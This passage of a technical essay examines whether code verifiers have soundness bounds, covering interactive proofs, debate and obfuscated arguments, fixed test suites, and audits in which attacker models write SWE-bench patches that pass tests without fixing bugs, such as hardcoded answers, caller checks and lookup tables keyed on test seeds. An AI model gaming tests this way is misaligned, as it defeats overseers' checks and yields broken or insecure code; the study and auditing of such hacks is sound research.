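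Suppose, for example, that a program P reports that graphs G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic. To test this with the graph non-isomorphism protocol, the checker picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its vertices, and runs P to see whether the result is isomorphic to G₁. A correct P answers yes exactly when the checker picked G₁. If the two graphs are isomorphic, P can do no better than chance, and twenty rounds will almost certainly expose the error. If P reports that the graphs are isomorphic, the checker looks for a renaming of the vertices that turns one graph into the other. It uses P to build the renaming one vertex at a time, then checks it directly.

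Freivalds' check similarly verifies matrix products. In each case the guarantee covers only the output being checked. A program that fails on one input in 2^64 will pass every check until it receives that input, when the checker will almost certainly catch the error. The checker therefore gives little protection against such a program if a developer uses it only to assign rewards during training, but shipping it with the program extends the protection for as long as the program runs. Both uses depend on researchers finding a separate checker for each problem.

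Amit and colleagues extend the same guarantee to language models, under the name Self-Proving models. They define a model's *verifiability* as the probability, averaged over a distribution of inputs, that it gives an answer and convinces the verifier. Verifiability replaces worst-case completeness, because nobody can expect a trained network to match the ideal prover on every input. Soundness remains a worst-case guarantee, which helps a user with a single question. An accuracy of 90% on a benchmark doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong, but a sound verifier almost certainly rejects a wrong answer.

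In Amit and colleagues' experiment on greatest common divisors, the most successful model had seen intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm during training. To test whether it had only learned to carry out the steps it had seen, they varied the number of steps in the training examples and computed how often a model that could only imitate that many steps would succeed. Every trained model succeeded more often than the rate computed for its number of steps.

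If the honest prover is efficient, as in a doubly-efficient proof, the trainer can run it to generate training examples. Otherwise, the trainer can sometimes choose a solution first and then construct a problem that it solves, but Amit and colleagues warn that a model may then learn the quirks of the construction. Their methods also need a separate model for each function.

### Certifying claims about every run of a system

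A weak verifier can check a claim about all runs of a finite-state system, not just one output, with a proven soundness bound. A model checker decides whether such a system, for example a hardware design, satisfies a formal property however it runs, such as that every request eventually gets an answer. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) presents the first model checker with interactive certification. A user with a small computer can ask an untrusted server to do the model checking, then check the answer by questioning the server.

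The server's solver uses binary decision diagrams, graphs that often store a Boolean function of many variables compactly. After solving the problem, the server sends the verifier a trace, which lists the operations it performed and the pairs of resulting functions it claims are equal. As in sumcheck, the protocol turns each Boolean function into a polynomial, here modulo the prime 2^61 − 1. Instead of repeating the operations, the verifier asks for the values of two supposedly equal polynomials at the same random point. It then works back through the trace, replacing each claim about the result of an operation with claims about its inputs, until only claims about single variables remain. Multiplying polynomials raises their degree, which would weaken the bound, so the protocol includes steps that replace powers such as x³ with x, which has the same values at x = 0 and x = 1.

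If the trace has N operations on n variables and contains a false assertion, the verifier accepts with probability at most (4nN + n)/p, where p is the prime. In the experiments this never exceeded 2.54 × 10^−7, or about one in four million.

Czerner and colleagues took their problems from a 2025 hardware model-checking competition and kept the 53 that iSMC could finish within 15 minutes:

| Measurement | Result |
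|---|---|
| Time to solve, compared with the established model checker NuSMV | 5.84 times as long on average |
| Time to solve and prove, compared with solving alone | 2.00 times as long on average |
| Verifier's speed compared with the prover's | 33.4 times as fast on average |
| Longest time the verifier needed | 3.6 seconds |

When the solver succeeds, proving an answer takes the server about as much computation as finding it. The general problem can still require exponential computation because the decision diagrams can grow exponentially. The selection of problems also left out the cases where iSMC ran out of time. Other certifying model checkers send a certificate without further interaction, and in the worst case these certificates grow exponentially with the length of the trace unless NP = coNP.

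Czerner and colleagues also describe a reversed protocol that saves memory but weakens the guarantee. In the original, the solver works from inputs to outputs while the protocol runs from outputs to inputs, so the server has to keep every intermediate diagram. The reversed protocol lets the server discard diagrams as it goes, but the prover learns the random points before it sends the polynomials they are meant to test, much like the sumcheck prover that knew r₁. The soundness bound then holds only if the prover keeps no memory of earlier queries. Czerner and colleagues consider that reasonable for software that may be faulty but isn't malicious, especially if the verifier can inspect its code. A language model that answers each query in a separate, empty context might meet this condition, but an agent that can write notes to a file would not.

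### Claims that rest on human judgement

Everything so far required a mathematical definition of the claim, but many claims about code have none, for example that a program does what a client asked for in plain English, or that its error messages are clear. Chen and colleagues model such a claim as a computation with access to an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions. The oracle might be a human expert, and the computation a review procedure that asks the expert a thousand questions and combines the answers into a verdict. The verifier's task is to confirm the verdict while asking the expert far fewer questions.

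Sumcheck fails when f is a human judgement, because in its last step the verifier must evaluate f at a random point outside the Boolean inputs. An expert can say whether a function in a program is safe, but no formula extends that judgement to a point such as (5, 7). For the same reason, the proof that IP = PSPACE does not *relativise*, which means it fails when both parties have access to an arbitrary oracle. The alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute holds that a result on interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

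No cleverer protocol can fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that interactive proofs can't relativise for all computations. Suppose a program has a thousand functions, one of which is bad, and the verdict is "approve" only if the expert would approve every function. A prover can claim that the expert approved them all. A verifier that asks the expert about ten functions has only a 1% chance of finding the bad one, and it has to ask about all thousand to be certain.

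Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the problem to ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same under any change to at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. To make such a computation give the wrong verdict, a prover has to falsify more than that fraction, which random spot checks can detect. If ε = 1%, the probability that 200 random checks miss every false answer is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%.

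The prover must not be able to change its answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. In one protocol, the prover commits to the full list of questions and answers by sending a hash, a short digest that fixes the list. It then proves that the computation accepts with the answers on this list. The verifier picks entries at random only after this proof, and asks the expert those questions.

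Another protocol drops robustness and assumes that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier compares them at one random point, using a single query to the oracle. One point is enough because two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point. The protocol suits a database, which has a standard encoding as such a polynomial, but not a human expert, who would again have to answer at a point that doesn't correspond to a meaningful question.

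| Assumption | Type of soundness | Verifier's oracle queries, up to small factors | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, and no question depends on an earlier answer | Statistical | σ/ε | grows with depth D |
| Robust, with d levels of questions that build on earlier answers | Statistical | σd/ε | grows with d × D |
| Robust | Computational | 1/ε | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Computational | 1 | grows with log n |

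The statistical protocols have a soundness error of 2^−σ. The computational protocol for robust computations has an error of at most 1/2, which repetition can reduce.

Code review may not be robust. Chen and colleagues argue that human judgement contains errors anyway, so a sensible procedure shouldn't depend on a few answers, and they suggest asking several people and taking the majority. That helps against careless reviewers but does little for a verdict that requires every function to be safe. If k people judge each of m functions, a prover can flip the verdict by falsifying just over half of the k answers about one function, or about 1/(2m) of all the answers. The verifier then needs about 2m spot checks, which is more work than asking about each function once.

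Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust. They assume that the verifier has a full description of the computation and lacks only the computing power to run it. They also leave open the case where nobody can write that description, as often happens when a model writes code that its supervisors couldn't have written.

### When soundness depends on cryptography

Sumcheck, the doubly-efficient proofs of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, and the standard protocol of iSMC are all statistically sound. Their bounds follow from counting the points at which two different polynomials can agree, so a better algorithm can't weaken them, as it could a computational soundness guarantee.

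The computational protocols of Chen and colleagues rely instead on problems that seem hard to solve. The protocol for robust computations assumes that no efficient prover can find two lists with the same hash. A prover that could do so might commit to a list of false answers, see which entries the verifier picked, and then reveal correct answers for those entries alone. The verifier would accept, and more spot checks wouldn't help. The protocol for low-degree oracles assumes that short solutions to certain systems of equations are hard to find.

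Such assumptions are plausible because many people have tried and failed to break them, but a prover trained to be more capable than those people might succeed.

### Debate with two provers

Adding a second prover is another way around the oracle problem. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models defend opposite answers before a weak judge. In the earlier example of a program with one bad function among a thousand, one prover claims that the expert would approve them all, and its opponent names the bad one. The judge then asks the expert about that function alone. Because the opponent finds the decisive question, the judge never has to evaluate anything at a meaningless point, and the method works with any oracle. The paper proves that debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, and this result does relativise.

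*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaces provers that have unlimited computing power with polynomial-time provers. Under suitable assumptions, a judge can verify any polynomial-time computation that uses human judgements while asking for only a constant number of those judgements. The models must be able to write out their reasoning so that a careful person with enough time could check all of it.

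Debate gives a weaker guarantee than soundness in the original sense, because it limits a dishonest prover only if that prover faces an honest opponent of comparable ability, whereas an interactive proof limits every prover without an opponent. According to Chen and colleagues, the debate guarantee depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which may not be true in a given setting. A similar arrangement in cloud computing sends the same job to several servers and requires at least one to be honest. Woodcock and colleagues point out that replication methods generally assume the servers fail independently, which is not the case when they run the same software. Two debaters that are copies of one model may likewise miss the same errors.

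A debate also makes the whole decision depend on very few human answers. The classical theory assumes that the verifier performs every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption in their analysis of people questioning a language model and bound the checker's own failures separately. In a debate, these failures could matter more than their average rate suggests, because a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards the questions that people most often get wrong.

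The best-known objection to debate is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater presents an argument with, say, a thousand steps, one of which contains an error that neither debater can find. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false, but if it picks a step at random, it will almost certainly pick a correct one and lose. The judge can't just accept the complaint that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a valid argument.

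Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, so it no longer has to find the false one. The prover may then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the thousand-step argument, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99.9%. At least one error is then more likely than not, so the conclusion remains in doubt. If the prover can't locate the error either, it can't show that a particular estimate is wrong. In this protocol, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

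The result requires stable arguments, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The thousand-step argument isn't stable, because raising each estimate from 99.9% to 100% turns a doubtful conclusion into a certain one. An honest prover therefore has to find an argument that doesn't depend on every step being perfect. For the claim that no function in a large program has a security hole, such an argument may not exist.

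## Does a fixed test suite have a soundness bound?

Developers who train code models rarely use any of these protocols. They mostly run tests, which take little compute and need no cooperation from the prover. Testing on fresh random inputs has a soundness bound, though for a weaker claim than correctness. A fixed test suite, which training runs normally use, has no soundness bound, because a program that stores the expected answers passes it every time.

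### What random testing proves

Suppose a program gives wrong answers on a fraction δ of its inputs. One random input misses the fault with probability 1 − δ, so m independent random inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − δ)^m.

If the program is wrong on one input in a thousand, δ is 0.001. The program passes 100 tests about 90% of the time, since 0.999^100 ≈ 0.90. With 3,000 tests its chance of passing falls to about 5%, and with 13,800 to about one in a million.

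If the verifier draws the inputs after the prover has submitted its program, this is a worst-case bound for every program that is wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs. But it only supports the claim that the program is wrong on less than one input in a thousand. A login function with a secret master password is wrong on almost no inputs, so testing 3,000 random passwords will almost certainly not expose it.

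The verifier also has to check answers on inputs that nobody chose in advance. It can use a trusted reference program or a check on the output, such as Freivalds' algorithm. Most bug fixes in a large codebase have neither, so developers write a few inputs with expected outputs and run the same tests every time.

### Fixed tests

Suppose a suite tests a sorting function on the lists (3, 1, 2) and (5, 4). A program can return (1, 2, 3) for the first, (4, 5) for the second and an empty list for everything else. This incorrect program always passes, so the soundness error is 1. Running the suite again doesn't reduce the error, just as repeating Freivalds' check with the same vector doesn't.

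A fixed suite can still carry a guarantee if someone drew its inputs at random. The formula above then holds for any program whose author knew nothing about the draw, and a weaker version covers all short programs at once. Fewer than 2^(L+1) programs are at most L bits long, so the chance that any of them is wrong on a fraction δ of inputs and still passes is at most

2^(L+1) × (1 − δ)^m.

This bound still holds after training, because it covers every short program that training could find. A short program has no room to store the answers to a very long suite, though the bound assumes it can't read them from a file. But for programs of up to 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, and δ = 0.001, getting the chance below 5% takes about 5.5 million tests. Hand-written suites are far smaller, and their inputs aren't random.

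### What repeated verdicts reveal

Verdicts can reveal hidden tests to a policy, just as they reveal a reused vector in Freivalds' check. Statisticians have the same problem with a holdout set, which is data they set aside to check a model built on other data. The first score on it is unbiased, but once the analyst uses that score to choose the next model, that model depends on the holdout data too.

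Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrate the effect on pure noise. They generate 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each, assign each label by coin toss, and split the examples evenly into a training set and a holdout set. An analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then builds a classifier that takes a vote across 500 of the strongest. The classifier scores over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy is 50% because the labels are random.

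Their simplest bound comes from counting the possible sequences of feedback. Suppose the holdout set gives a misleading result with probability at most β for any model chosen without using it. After k yes-or-no answers, the analyst has received one of 2^k possible sequences, and each sequence determines the next model. The chance of a misleading result for that model is therefore at most 2^k × β.

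For 3,000 fixed random tests and δ = 0.001, β is about 5%. After four verdicts the bound is 80%, and after five it exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Each verdict doubles the bound, and offsetting that takes about 693 more tests, since 0.999^693 is about 1/2. A training run that samples eight programs on each of ten visits to a task produces 80 verdicts and would need about 55,000 extra tests for that one task. A real policy may learn much less from its verdicts than this worst case allows, but nobody can prove that from the test results.

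Limiting the answers helps if one of the two verdicts is rare. An algorithm that Dwork and colleagues call SparseValidate stops after it has raised a set number of alarms. With a thousand queries and at most three alarms, there are about 2^27 possible sequences of answers instead of 2^1000, and the number of extra tests needed drops from about 693,000 to 19,000. This doesn't suit a training run, because once a policy passes about half its attempts, both verdicts are common and almost every one gives a full bit of information.

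Their other algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise it returns the holdout score plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. The noise hides the influence of any single example. The number of queries can then grow exponentially with the size n of the holdout set, as long as the analyst overfits at most about n² times.

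*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies the same idea to machine learning competitions. Its leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. The leaderboard's error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) gives a randomised version that lowers the error from about 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4, where n is the number of test examples.

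Under a standard assumption about hard computational problems, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen queries. The Ladder avoids this limit by not giving most submissions their own score, but RLVR needs a reward for every attempt. A trainer could still use such a mechanism with a second, hidden test suite and consult it occasionally, for example to decide when to stop training.

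All of these results assume that the tests are a random sample, and they guarantee only that the score on the sample is close to the score on the population it came from. Tests that a developer wrote to confirm one particular fix are not a random sample.

### Attacking real test suites

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from bug reports in open-source Python projects. Each comes with the developers' own fix, known as the gold patch, and with tests from the same change. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measures how easily a language model can pass such tests without fixing the bug:

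1. An attacker model receives the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It proposes up to three patches that pass the tests without solving the issue.
2. The patches in which the attacker has high confidence run against the tests in the task's own software environment.
3. Each patch that passes goes through a comparison with the gold patch, first by text and then by behaviour. For the second comparison, another model writes a script that runs the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs.

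A task counts as hackable if some passing patch gives a different result from the gold patch on any of these inputs. The sample is the first 50 tasks in the dataset, minus one whose gold patch failed.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, mean of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch, mean of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

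Some of the patches are plain cheating. One returns the literal text "memoryview" for any input of that type, because the test happens to use that text. Another looks up which function called it and behaves correctly only if the caller is one of two tests. Other patches may be legitimate alternatives to the gold patch, so Rajan also reports the stricter count in the last column.

The comparison with the gold patch also kept the audit from counting correct patches as hacks. When the attacker did not see the gold patch, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the gold fix itself.

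A soundness error depends only on the verifier, so none of these percentages is one. The rate rose from 22.4% to 57.8% when the attacker changed and the tests stayed the same. Each rate is a lower bound on the share of tasks whose tests accept a patch that differs from the gold one. Over three runs, the stronger attacker found such a patch for 35 of the 49 tasks. If the patch is wrong and always passes, the soundness error for that task is 1. The attacker had only a few attempts at each task, so its failure on the other 14 doesn't prove that no such patch exists. A policy may get thousands of attempts, although it normally doesn't see the tests or the gold patch.

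Rajan's work on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark whose graders check scientific results, shows that a failed attack is weak evidence that a grader is sound. An agent had up to an hour per task to find a way past the grader and failed on all 61 tasks that finished. A simple script then damaged correct outputs, for example by rescaling numbers or replacing them with invalid values. Five of 40 graders accepted damaged outputs, including four that the agent had failed to get past.

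Careful repair doesn't produce a soundness bound either. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) define a task in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* as valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails, which amounts to zero soundness error and zero completeness error. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in an earlier benchmark, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected defects. The final check covered two programs for each of the 642 remaining tasks, a correct reference patch that always passes and an empty patch that always fails.

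Rajan then attacked 100 of the repaired tasks and found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table with the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejects only the two arguments the tests try.

### Wrong patches in training data

Incorrect patches can also pass a fixed test suite when nobody is trying to exploit it. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applies stronger tests to 11,041 patches that had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests, all from the benchmark's 30 highest-ranked agents. The stronger tests reject 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%.

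Rajan examined patches used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its developers fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded attempts at programming tasks, keeping only attempts whose patches passed the tests. Among 873 of these patches whose text differed from the gold patch, 60.7% behaved differently from it on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the issue describes. A reviewing model checked each patch in the 19.4% against the issue and classified 60 as wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. Most of the others differed in harmless ways, such as formatting or the order of results.

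One of the wrong patches recognises the tests' random seeds and looks up the answers in a stored table. Another stops a login service from requiring an encrypted connection.

The 6.9% figure depends on language models at every step. Models wrote the inputs for the comparison, and every reviewer was a model from the same family, with no human labels. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 patches first judged wrong and judged 32 others wrong, so the rate could be from 6.4%, if both models must call a patch wrong, to 10.5%, if either is enough. The patches came from 12 of 123 code repositories, which were not chosen at random, and the comparison may have missed some differences. Smaller audits of two other public training sets gave 5.4% and 2.3%.

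These figures are shares of the accepted patches, so calculating a false positive rate would require data on the rejected patches too. The figures don't measure whether the wrong patches harmed the trained model.

The audit suggests getting fresh coins by drawing new inputs after each submission and comparing the program's results with those of the gold patch. The (1 − δ)^m bound would then apply to the claim that the program agrees with the gold patch on nearly all inputs, not to the claim that it is correct. More than half of the 873 patches disagree with the gold patch on some input, but the reviewer called only 60 wrong. Requiring full agreement for a reward would therefore reject many correct programs.

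### Tests that reject correct code

Ordinary test suites already reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, chosen because its model o3 did not consistently solve them. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% the tests required details of one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task never mentioned. The audited tasks were not a random sample, and the flawed ones make up about 16% of the full benchmark.

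In one of these tasks, the issue is a request for a diagram tool to take account of Python's type annotations. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. A correct fix that gives this function another name fails before the tests check its behavior.

It is harder to prove that a test is too strict than that it is too weak, because a program that fails may be wrong, while a single wrong program that passes proves the test too weak. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) uses two language models to look for overly strict tests. Both models read each task and its tests, and they flag the task if both judge that some reasonable correct fix would fail. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. On tasks already known to be overly strict or sound, they caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

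A model then loosened the flagged tests, and 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed them passed when rerun. Looser tests accept more patches whether or not the originals were too strict, so Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. With those tests, 29% of failed patches passed. The higher pass rate for flagged tests supports the flags, but it doesn't show that all of the 61% are correct, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges.

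Both kinds of error also affect the newer benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the original SWE-Bench Pro is broken, in some cases because the tests are too strict and in others because they let incomplete fixes pass. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose main defect was a requirement that appeared only in the tests.

If a suite rejects a correct program every time, its completeness error is 1. If it also accepts a program that stores the expected answers, its soundness error is 1 too. In the diagram task, an honest fix with another function name would get a reward of 0, while a fake with the right name and stored answers could get 1. The reward gap 1 − ε_c − ε_s, which favors honest programs when it is positive, is then −1.

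A policy can also pass such tests by remembering the original fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later history.

Adding tests can make a suite accept fewer wrong programs, but it can't make the suite accept a correct program it already rejects, because a program must pass every test. A new test may also cause the suite to reject more correct programs. Rajan asked a model to write tests that would block known exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. Some used a wrong import path, and one expected a function to decode text that it is meant to encode.

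Another language model, used as a judge, missed many of these defects. It reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. It is more reliable to keep a new test only if the gold patch passes it and the exploit fails it. Using this rule, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-agent-LM data. Each test blocks a known wrong patch, but the enlarged suite is still fixed, so a program can also store the answers to the new tests.

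### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Software engineers look for bugs by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this to verifiers. The fuzzer takes a task with a known answer and generates particular kinds of wrong submissions, such as a program that prints the expected answer without returning it, or one that handles only the visible tests. Both the verifier being tested and a stricter one then check each submission. A wrong submission that only the first accepts points to a bug.

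On small Python tasks, a deliberately weak verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. When it ignored printed text and checked the returned value, it accepted 26. With hidden tests added as well, it accepted none.

If the verifier accepts a wrong program, it has a bug, and finding that bug before training takes very little work. The verifier may still have bugs if it accepts none of the wrong programs tested. Ray states that a rate of zero holds only for the generated cases. One could conclude more if those cases were independent random draws. A verifier that accepts a fraction p of the fuzzer's wrong programs would then accept none of 100 with probability (1 − p)^100, which is about 5% for p = 0.03. Zero out of 100 would therefore be good evidence that the false positive rate is below about 3% on programs from that fuzzer. The strict verifier's hidden tests are also fixed, so a program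 that stored their answers would pass, but the fuzzer couldn't generate one.

Fuzzing should also include correct submissions in unusual forms. Ray warns that a stricter verifier may reject more valid work. The code experiment couldn't measure this effect because all 100 of its programs were wrong.

Gupta and Joshi caution that error rates on a fixed set of outputs may understate how often a policy in training produces errors it can exploit, though nobody has measured this directly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds in small simulated training runs that audits provide information about such errors that the rewards don't, and that hacks become less likely as audits cover a larger share of the errors.

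## Does a verifier trained on execution results have a soundness bound?

Running tests requires a working software environment for every task and gives only a pass or a fail. A learned code verifier can instead predict whether a program is correct, but it generally has no soundness bound. Training keeps its error low on average over programs like those in the training data, but a policy trained on its scores soon writes programs unlike those.

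### Learning from test results

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built a verifier of this kind for agents that fix bugs. An agent works over many turns, reading files, editing code and running commands, and the full record of an attempt is its trajectory. The verifier learns as follows:

1. Two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt tasks from four public collections. They produced over 400,000 trajectories, of which about 100,000 were usable.
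2. The task's tests run on each final patch. Shum and colleagues label the trajectory "resolved" if the patch passes and "unresolved" if it doesn't.
3. A language model with 30 billion parameters reads the trajectory and the patch, and learns to answer YES for resolved and NO for unresolved.
4. For a new trajectory, the score compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

score = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

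If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. This score is the reward.

Because the labels come from tests, the verifier also learns the tests' mistakes. A patch that passes by storing the expected answers becomes an example of a correct patch. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy. They drop tasks that no attempt solved, since the tests may be too strict, but this doesn't address tests that are too weak. They expect a large and varied dataset to average out the remaining errors. Averaging helps with errors that vary at random from task to task, but not with errors that many test suites share, such as never checking whether a patch weakened security.

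A learned verifier can also write tests instead of predicting their results. *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model with 0.6 billion parameters to write them. The model earns a reward if its tests pass on a solution known to be correct, and a larger one if they reach more of the program's branches. On MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python problems, using the model's tests to choose among GPT-4o-mini's solutions gave an accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 71.3% for choosing at random.

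These rewards never involve a wrong program, so a test that runs every branch but checks only that the result is a list would earn the full coverage reward while rejecting almost nothing. Shi and colleagues suggest code mutation, which makes small deliberate changes to programs, as a possible remedy. The model can write new tests for each submission, which resembles the fresh random coin flips of a verifier in an interactive proof. But nobody has proved that the new tests catch every wrong program with some minimum probability, which a soundness bound would also require.

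### Average error and worst-case error

Learning theory does provide guarantees for trained verifiers. In the simplest setting, the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and at least one verifier in a finite class H labels every possible example correctly. Suppose a learner picks any verifier in H that agrees with all n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is then at most

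(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a million candidate verifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, this is about 0.18%.

The bound concerns the average example, whereas soundness concerns the worst one. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses a class of verifiers for which average and worst-case error differ greatly. Suppose there are a million possible outputs and exactly one, unknown, is wrong. If all outputs are equally likely, a verifier that accepts everything errs one time in a million, but its soundness error is 1 because it always accepts the wrong output. A learner that must never accept the wrong output has to reject each output until it has seen its label, so it may wrongly reject 999,999 of them. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept everything until that happens and make no mistakes afterwards.

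Training a policy amounts to searching for such outputs. Suppose the policy writes a correct program 20% of the time and an ordinary wrong one 79.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% are wrong programs with a misleading feature that always makes the verifier accept them. The verifier also accepts 80% of the correct programs and 5% of the ordinary wrong ones. Its false positive rate is about 5.1%, barely above the 5% it would be without the rare exploit.

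The idealised trainer from the earlier calculation, which reweights outputs by their acceptance rates, then gives these results:

| Round | Correct programs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 70% | 0.86 |
| 30 | 20% | 0.96 |
| 40 | 3% | 0.99 |

Training works well at first because correct programs replace the ordinary wrong ones. Once those are gone, the exploit starts to replace correct programs because the verifier accepts it more often. Training should stop around round 3, but the reward keeps rising and so doesn't show when to stop. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) reported this pattern, called overoptimisation, in which the score from a fixed reward model kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

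### Two verifiers that select equally well

Developers often evaluate a learned verifier by having it pick the best of several attempts at each task. Shum and colleagues found that this is a poor guide to how well the verifier works as a reward in training. They compared two early verifiers, A and B, which improved results by 4.7% and 4.5% when used for selection. When they used the verifiers' scores as rewards, the policy improved steadily with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

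Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training uses every score. Suppose three correct attempts score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.4. Selection works because the top attempt is correct. But the average score is 0.46, so GRPO gives a positive advantage to the incorrect attempt that scored 0.5 and negative advantages to the correct ones that scored 0.3 and 0.2.

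AUC (area under the curve) measures this kind of misordering. It is the probability that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect order gives 1. In the example, two of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.33. Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's.

Shum and colleagues also measured calibration. A verifier is calibrated if, for instance, 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct. To measure calibration error, they sorted the attempts into ten ranges by score, compared the average score in each range with the share of correct attempts, and averaged the differences, weighted by the number of attempts in each range. A's calibration error was about a third of B's.

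A calibrated score does not always give the policy the same average update as true correctness would. If half of all attempts are correct, a verifier that scores every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the policy learns nothing from it. Calibration and AUC also depend on the set of attempts, which changes as the policy trains.

The comparison doesn't show whether AUC or calibration made the difference, because verifier A was better on both. A's training data was also more varied. Both were trained on 20,000 trajectories, but A's came from several models and task collections, while B's came from one collection and included no attempts by the Qwen models.

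Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) found in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that better calibration can make the worst errors larger. They had a language model judge programs without running them, then corrected its scores with a rising curve fitted to test results. The judge had scored most programs too low, so the correction raised the scores and cut the average error by 30%. But it also raised the scores of wrong programs that the judge had already overrated, increasing their average excess from 0.52 to 0.76. A rising curve also can't fix the ranking, because it never moves a lower-scored program above a higher-scored one.

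### What the learned score adds to tests

The finished verifier, SWE-RM, has an AUC of 0.768 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, so it misorders nearly a quarter of the pairs of correct and incorrect attempts. Using it to pick one of 32 attempts still raised that model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%.

For training, Shum and colleagues combined the score with the tests:

| Outcome of the attempt | Reward |
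|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | 1 + score |
| The patch fails the tests | score |
| The agent didn't finish | score − 0.5 |

The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so a patch that passes the tests never gets a lower reward than one that fails. The score mainly separates attempts with the same test result. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, the policy can't learn anything from the tests alone, but the more promising attempts can still get higher scores. Combining the score with the tests doesn't correct the tests' errors, since a wrong patch that passes still gets at least as much reward as a correct patch that fails.

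With the combined reward, the policy solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. These 3 points correspond to 15 of the 500 tasks. The combined reward also gave the best result on four other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM and tests | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
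| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

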